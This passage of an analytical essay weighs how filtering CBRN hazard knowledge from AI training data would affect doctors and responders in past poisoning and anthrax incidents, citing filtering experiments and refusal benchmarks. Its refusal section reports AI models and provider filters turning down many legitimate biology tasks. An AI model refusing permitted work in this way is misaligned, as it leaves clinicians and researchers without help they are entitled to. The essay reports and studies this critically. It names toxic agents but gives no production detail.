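Extra computing brings smaller and smaller improvements, so a 7,000-fold slowdown can correspond to a much smaller gap in medical knowledge. The exam results are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored close to guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token removal slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

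Token filtering also made answers to common health questions much worse. Another AI model rated them roughly ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's answers. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another said fluently that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Any doctor would reject the claim about bone cysts, but a fluent false statement about a rare poison would be much harder to spot.

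Developers can reduce this danger by teaching a filtered model to decline questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford gave their models the same refusal training. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while refusing few ordinary ones. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

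But the filtered models were worse at telling different kinds of medical text apart, such as neurology and infectious disease. If a filter removed text about both making nerve agents and treating people exposed to them, it might be hard to teach the model to refuse questions about production and refer questions about treatment to a poisons service.

The study shows that a filter can separate two neighbouring subjects fairly cleanly. Separating harmful from protective knowledge about the same poison is harder, because both use the same names and often appear in the same paragraph. A token filter can remove part of a paragraph, but developers have to teach the classifier which parts to remove. If they instead filter out all of toxicology or infectious disease, the exam results suggest how much clinical ability the model could lose in those fields.

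Another approach lets developers draw the line differently for different users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. With the research firm AE Studio, Anthropic tested a method called GRAM, which confines each hazardous subject to a part of the model that the developer can delete. With four such parts, a single training run gave 16 possible versions of the model, and the method worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. In principle, a developer could keep a toxicology part in a version for hospitals. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and it warns that some dual-use knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

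### Which response documents a filter would catch

O'Brien and colleagues randomly sampled the documents their filters had removed. Most of the sampled documents from the final training stage were scientific papers or web pages, and the papers were commonly on biomedicine, public health and virology. Even the filter that used a classifier removed a review of infection in Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients and a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics. The loss of the antibiotics article matters because doctors treated the surviving inhalation anthrax patients in 2001 with combinations of antibiotics.

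Many of the documents the filters removed were not hazardous by any definition. They included an article on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting code. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword search caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues expect that better classifiers would wrongly remove fewer documents.

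Most of the terms in a published random sample of 100 filter keywords come from virology and laboratory work, but the sample also includes "microcephaly", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which all occur in clinical writing. Because two keywords anywhere in a document are enough to flag it, long documents are more likely to be flagged than short ones. A filter that works on whole documents could remove all the general advice in Gent and Milton's handbook because of one agent sheet, while a token filter could keep that advice.

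The *Deep Ignorance* filter covers only biology, so the anthrax letters are the one incident of the seven that falls directly within its subject. Anthropic's and OpenAI's CBRN filters also cover chemical and radiological hazards, but neither company has published a list of what it removed. The table below is therefore a judgement based on how the published filters work and where each kind of knowledge appears.

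| Response knowledge | Where else a model could learn it | Probable loss from a CBRN filter |
|---|---|---|
| Toxidromes | Texts on pesticide poisoning and drug overdoses | Small, unless the filter removes toxicology as a whole |
| Antidotes | Pharmacology and ordinary hospital practice | Small for atropine or naloxone; larger for how well a drug works against one rare agent |
| Choice of detector | Physics textbooks and radiation protection manuals | Small for the limits of a Geiger counter; larger for polonium poisoning itself |
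| Decontamination | Advice on industrial accidents | Small for undressing and washing; larger for how long an agent stays on surfaces |
| Case reports | News stories and inquiry reports | Large, because they name the agent throughout |

Case reports are probably the most likely to be filtered out by mistake. One method that Chen and colleagues tried only measured how densely the names of dangerous agents appeared in a document. The Berlin doctors' paper on Alexei Navalny's treatment would score highly on this measure, although it was written to help other doctors treat patients. Chen and colleagues found that adding the method brought no consistent benefit and left it out of their final filter. But a classifier trained on examples could also wrongly flag such papers if few of its harmless examples discuss treatment.

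Filtering may also remove knowledge of how an agent behaves outside the body, because attackers can use it as well as defenders. The police who entered Skripal's house and the officials who advised Brentwood both lacked this kind of knowledge. A cautious developer would have more reason to remove it than to remove the dose schedule for an antidote. The resulting model would be fairly good at helping responders treat the patient but poor at helping them protect everyone else.

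None of these experiments tested whether a filtered model can recognise a toxidrome, choose an antidote, pick the right detector or advise on decontamination. The closest measurements are the medical exams in Rathi and Radford's study, where medicine was the filter's intended target, and the school and college science questions in the other studies. Good scores on ordinary biology do not show that a model can tell a nerve agent from an opioid.

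Researchers could check some of this now. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone could give both the same descriptions of anthrax patients and compare the answers. They withheld the removed documents as a precaution against misuse, so outsiders cannot search them for treatment guidelines. The models are also small and weak by current standards. If both failed to recognise anthrax, researchers would learn little about what filtering would take away from a model good enough for a doctor to consult.

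## What an AI model could have added in each case

Suppose the responders in the four main cases could have consulted a modern AI assistant. This section compares an unfiltered model, a model whose developers filtered out most writing on chemical, biological and radiological weapons but kept ordinary medicine and physics, and the same filtered model with a search tool or a set of vetted documents. Each model can draw only on what had been published at the time, and the responders can tell it only what they believed at that point, including their mistakes.

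Nobody has tested whether an AI model would have helped in these cases, so the entries in the table are judgements. They also assume that someone had time to type a question, which is doubtful at a hospital that had stopped registering its patients. The table omits the Florida case because Larry Bush thought of anthrax without help.

| Case and time | Fact that broke the deadlock | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Filtered model with search or documents |
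|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, about 9 a.m. | The signs matched pesticide poisoning | Very likely to supply it | Likely | Likely, with advice on sarin as well |
| Washington, 15 October | Spores can escape from a sealed letter | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Washington, 18 October | A postal worker with a cough might have anthrax | Only if told about the letters | Less likely, even if told | Likely, if the doctor mentions the job |
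| London, 15 November | A Geiger counter cannot rule out polonium inside the body | Very likely | Likely | Likely |
| Salisbury, about 5 p.m. | The poison might be an organophosphate | Possible, but below opioids on the list | Much the same | Much the same |
| Salisbury, about 9 p.m. | The same, once people knew who Skripal was | Likely | Likely | Likely |

### Tokyo and London

By nine o'clock, the doctors at St. Luke's could have told an AI assistant that many people had come from the subway with sore eyes, dim vision and trouble breathing, and that two were in cardiac arrest. If they had also mentioned small pupils, any model that had learned ordinary toxicology would probably have suggested an organophosphate. The doctors might then have given the first dose of atropine an hour earlier. Filtering hazard knowledge out of the model's training data would have made little difference, since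 organophosphate pesticides produce the same signs.

An unfiltered model would have had more of an advantage with Ishimatsu's next problem, whether to give pralidoxime for sarin. It could have immediately given him the answer he later learned from a visiting military doctor's lecture notes. A filtered model could have provided only the fact that pralidoxime treats pesticide poisoning, which he already knew. With a military treatment manual to read, the filtered model would have done as well as the unfiltered one, but few hospitals had any documents on sarin, and the others would have gained more from the manual than from a filtered model.

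In London, responders needed to know whether a negative Geiger counter reading ruled out radioactive poisoning. Answering that takes school physics and a little knowledge of how laboratories test for swallowed radioactive material. A filtered model with almost no information about polonium as a poison might still recommend sending urine to a specialist laboratory. It could also have named the institutions that do such work. The hospital treating Litvinenko got contact details for the Atomic Weapons Establishment only on 21 November, six days after the reading.

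An assistant could probably have saved more time here than in any of the other main cases. But Andres Virchis would have had to ask about the reading, and he had little reason to doubt it. He might instead have typed in the whole case, and a model given the vomiting, hair loss and failing bone marrow would probably have listed radiation, chemotherapy drugs and thallium. From 16 November, though, he would also have included a poisons unit's preliminary results pointing to thallium, and a model could easily have given them too much weight, as John Henry did. An assistant with access to a poisons database might at least have asked about nerve damage.

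### Washington

At Brentwood, an unfiltered model might well have repeated the officials' mistake, because its training data would have reflected what scientists then believed about anthrax spores. If a manager had described the sorting machines and the compressed air, the model might have given a more cautious answer based on general reasoning about dust and machinery, which filtering does not remove.

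The doctor who saw the 55-year-old Brentwood worker on 18 October needed to connect the man's symptoms to his job. A fever and a cough suggest a virus, but in a man who sorted mail in the building that handled the Daschle letter, they also suggest anthrax. The letters were too recent to be in any model's training data, so even an unfiltered model would have needed that news from the doctor or a search tool. A search would also have found the Postmaster General's assurance, given that same day, that the workers were not at risk. A good assistant would have recommended a blood culture anyway, but a doctor who believed the assurance might not have mentioned the patient's job.

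An assistant might have helped more with the CDC's e-mail, where the Canadian report on anthrax letters was unread. It would not have needed to learn about anthrax in training to sort the messages and pick out a report of experiments on letters, because the report included the reasons it was important. A scientist would still have had to follow it up.

### Salisbury, hour by hour

At about 5 p.m. on 4 March, the crews could have described two unconscious people with pinpoint pupils, vomiting and failing breathing, one of whom had also had seizures. A model would have been right to put opioids first. It might have added organophosphates because two people had collapsed together and naloxone had done nothing at first. But the crews would also have reported that Sergei Skripal improved slightly after more naloxone, not knowing that they had given him atropine instead. Any assistant would have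 reasoned from that mistaken report, and one that was better at weighing evidence would have favoured an overdose more firmly.

Hughes found that by about 9 p.m. the police knew enough about Skripal's background to realise that they might have a major incident. Given his history and the patients' signs, all three assistants would probably have suggested a cholinesterase test. By then a police officer with CBRN training was thinking of organophosphates, so an assistant would have helped mainly by getting his idea to the doctors sooner and in a form they could act on.

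The blood test results came at about 4 a.m. on Tuesday, 36 hours after the collapse. Hughes reports that the doctors considered organophosphates on Monday but does not give the hour they decided to test. If they ordered the test between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. that day, the 36 hours divide as follows.

| Period | Length | What took the time | Could an assistant have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:45 to about 9 p.m. Sunday | About 5 hours | Nobody had yet suspected the right family | Somewhat |
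| 9 p.m. Sunday to the order on Monday | 11 to 21 hours | The suspicion had not led to a test | Yes, if the doctors had acted on its advice |
| The order to 4 a.m. Tuesday | 10 to 20 hours | Taking, moving and testing blood | No |

Ordering the test at 9 p.m. on Sunday would therefore have produced a result between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. on Monday, 11 to 21 hours sooner than the actual result, assuming the laboratory worked just as quickly overnight. The doctors could then have started the specific antidotes earlier, though it is uncertain how much these help against a Novichok.

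Even if the doctors had ordered the test at 5:30 p.m., soon after the patients arrived, the earliest result on these assumptions would have come at 3:30 a.m., too late for the police officers who entered Skripal's house at about 2 a.m. The officers needed advice on protection before anyone could confirm the poison. An unfiltered model might have warned them that some nerve agents stay on surfaces for a long time. A filtered model might not have known this, but it could have given them the general rules about faces and equipment, which would probably have protected Nick Bailey and Oliver Bell.

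An assistant could have suggested testing the front door early in the search for the source, since both Skripals had used it, but it could not have sped up the sampling.

### Delays that better advice would not have shortened

Laboratory work also limited what a model could have added in London. A model might have argued with the people who doubted the first sign of polonium, but they already had experts present and reasonably wanted a second sample. In Moscow, the doctors had too little naloxone and no warning from the security service, and no model could have obtained that warning for them.

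An assistant would not have made officials listen either. The police at Amesbury discounted a correct warning from trained paramedics. If an officer had asked a chatbot, he would probably have mentioned the needles and Charlie Rowley's drug use first. Some evidence suggests that this kind of framing affects AI advice. MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test* reports on a *Nature Medicine* study of OpenAI's health assistant. The assistant was more likely to recommend less urgent care when a friend or relative in the scenario played down the patient's symptoms. A police officer who was confident that drugs were the cause could have had the same effect.

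Goiânia is the clearest case where prompting responders to consider the right class of hazard, in this case radiation, might have saved lives. An assistant that asked what the first patient had been working on would have been more useful than one with detailed knowledge of caesium.

### Tests of models on poisoning cases

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test language models on emergencies like these, though several cover related topics. None of the studies described here compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one.

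*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five short written cases, three times each: an opioid overdose, a drowning, an animal bite, a lightning strike and frostbite. Both models received full marks for diagnosis and for judging urgency. Claude also received full marks for first-aid advice, while GPT-4o averaged 1.5 out of 2. Both models are now old, and current ones would presumably do at least as well. But the study did not test the harder part of the Salisbury problem, which was recognizing a poisoning that only looked like an overdose.

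*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared notes that models and physicians wrote for patients with acute poisoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did best on drug poisoning. For pesticides and biological toxins, it matched the physicians, while ChatGPT scored significantly lower than both. For gas poisoning, mostly carbon monoxide, there was no significant difference. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek may have learned more from Chinese toxicology databases and guidelines. That is a guess, but if it is right, training data affected performance on pesticides, the category closest to nerve agents, and filtering out pesticide toxicology would do real harm. The patients' records already concerned poisoning, however, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model would suspect poisoning in the first place.

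*Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology* (2026) comes closer to the first hours of a real case. Researchers, some from Munich's poison centre, trained small language models to identify the poisons in a patient from free-text reports and clinical measurements. The training rewarded correct answers and penalised both missed and invented substances. The researchers found the results promising in a preliminary comparison with other models and one medical expert, though one expert is a weak basis for comparison. Penalising invented poisons is sensible because users would soon stop paying attention to an assistant that often suggested exotic agents.

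Researchers have also begun giving leading models written cases of anthrax, smallpox and similar diseases, mixed with cases of more common illnesses that resemble them. This design suits the present question better because it can reveal false alarms as well as missed cases. However, written cases are usually clearer than real ones. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology*, a review, warns that poisoning records are often incomplete and that patients can be vague about what they took and when. Hughes heard that the signs of nerve agent poisoning do not necessarily appear in predictable combinations. A commentary, UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the real test of diagnostic AI for patients is how it handles such incomplete information, and judged that human clinicians were better at this when the commentary was published.

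### Why replaying the famous cases would mislead

Giving an unfiltered model the facts of the Salisbury case would test its recall of news coverage. It would probably name a Novichok, because its training data contain thousands of pages about the Skripals. Changing the names would not help much, because few other news stories share details such as a retired spy and his daughter being found on a bench.

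A replay would also exaggerate how much filtering weakens a model. A filter is likely to remove many reports of these incidents, and only the unfiltered model could reproduce the answer from those reports. In a new kind of attack, neither model would have been trained on a published account, and the gap between them could be much smaller.

Hindsight can also make a test too easy, because whoever writes it knows which question matters. A question about what a Geiger counter can miss, for example, already suggests radiation that the counter didn't detect. A fairer test would use invented cases, most of them ordinary overdoses and infections, and release the facts in the order a crew would learn them. Some of those facts should be wrong, and one could be modeled on the swapped vials in the ambulance. Examiners should record when the assistant first suggests the right family of agents, what test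 it recommends and how often it raises a rare poison without cause.

### Models that refuse to answer

With leading commercial models, refusal is a more likely obstacle than a lack of knowledge. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often models refuse legitimate biology questions, and their results look quite different.

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists. Of these, 398 asked for information that a model should not give the general public, and 144 were harmless. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The two strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered 76.3% and 78.7%.

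Even those two models rarely refused the questions a doctor is most likely to ask. The benchmark had six questions on symptoms, vaccines and treatments, and six on diagnosis and surveillance. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused none of the 12, and Opus 4.7 consistently refused one. The refusals were concentrated in subjects such as the evolution of germs and the history and politics of biological weapons. The result is reassuring for anthrax, though 12 questions are a small sample and the benchmark does not cover nerve agents or radiation.

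In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found far more refusals. They gave AI agents 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden danger, such as a request to produce a protein that turned out to be a toxin. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, three times on each task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones, and nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often.

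Most of these refusals came from a separate filter that the provider runs on requests before the model reasons about them. The filter on GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Combinations that refused many legitimate tasks also refused many dangerous ones (the correlation was 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen". Wintermute and colleagues do not regard every refusal of a legitimate task as a mistake, because some of the research could be misused.

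The benchmarks differ mainly in their tasks. Marshall and colleagues' harmless questions were mostly short and conceptual, while Wintermute and colleagues set long research tasks with data files attached. A doctor asking about symptoms is closer to the short questions, but a public health laboratory analysing an unknown germ during an outbreak is closer to the research tasks, and its assistant might stop working.

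Refusal is easier to fix than ignorance. A provider can relax its refusal filter for a hospital or a poisons service, while a model that never learned something needs documents or more training. A doctor who gets a refusal also knows to look elsewhere, whereas a model trained without the relevant knowledge may give a fluent wrong answer, as the experiments on removing medicine from training data showed. However, a refusal filter that reacts to the name of an agent could block a request because the doctor has pasted in the treatment guideline, the very document that would supply the missing knowledge.

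Refusal policies can also change without warning. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on 2 July, five to seven weeks after the first runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Their answers to harmless questions hardly changed. Even so, a hospital that relied on one of these models would need to keep testing it.

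### Whether the cases count against filtering

No responder in any of these incidents had a language model. People, laboratories and documents supplied nearly every answer that arrived. Filtering a model's training data leaves those sources in place, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still read documents. On this view, the existing sources eventually worked, and filtering deprives responders of at most some of the benefit a new source could add.

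Critics of filtering can reply that the right knowledge came too late for four people in Goiânia, and that luck played a large part in several other cases. A model is available at any hour, so responders would depend less on chance events such as a detective seeing a relevant television interview. Doctors may also come to rely on models more than they do now. If they ask a model first, a confident but incomplete answer could stop them from calling an expert who knows the agent.

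The critics' better argument is that a doctor must suspect a substance before looking it up, which limited the usefulness of the poisons database in Litvinenko's case. Search tools for AI models can have the same weakness. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) divided 1,343 reference articles on drugs into 8,759 passages for a model to consult, and designed the search to prioritize the drug in question. That suits a doctor who knows what the patient has taken, but the doctors in Salisbury had no substance name to search for.

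Defenders of filtering can answer this by organising the documents around signs. The Joint Trauma System's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Injury Part I* (2026), a US military guideline, has a section on identifying the agent. One version of the guideline tells staff to check consciousness, breathing, eyes, secretions and skin, and to compare the findings with known toxidromes. A hospital could give its model a chart of these signs and toxidromes with every question, so that nobody had to suspect a nerve agent first. The CBRN officer in Salisbury did much the same by hand with his list of signs.

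That solution requires somebody to build the tool. A family doctor or paramedic using a general chatbot would have only what the model had learned, so much depends on whether the filter leaves ordinary toxicology in the training data. If it does, the model can still suggest an organophosphate as the cause. If the filter removes the whole subject, the critics are right about family doctors and paramedics, who are likely to see the first patient.

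More knowledge would not automatically make an assistant better, either. The invented odds used earlier were 10,000 overdoses for every nerve agent poisoning. At those odds, an assistant that wrongly raised the possibility of a nerve agent in 1% of overdoses would give 100 false alarms for each real case, and crews would learn to ignore it. An unfiltered model would not necessarily do this, but someone would have to test it on many ordinary overdoses to find out.

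Knowledge of exposure is harder to exempt safely from filtering. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only the most dangerous material from training data, such as instructions for obtaining live high-risk pathogens, and leaving information about symptoms, treatment and diagnosis open to everyone. They would give only verified scientists access to some knowledge of how germs travel through the air. A health department would presumably qualify, but the manager of a sorting office might not.

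Filtering hazard knowledge out of a model's training data would have made little difference at Brentwood in 2001, because hardly anyone knew then that sealed letters could leak anthrax spores. Scientists have since studied these leaks, so an unfiltered model could now warn a postal manager, but a filter that removed their papers would also remove that warning. Defenders of filtering can fairly say that the warning belongs in official guidance, where a manager should find it without asking an AI model. The warning would then help only if the guidance reached the manager in time, and the response in October 2001 failed to get guidance to managers in time.
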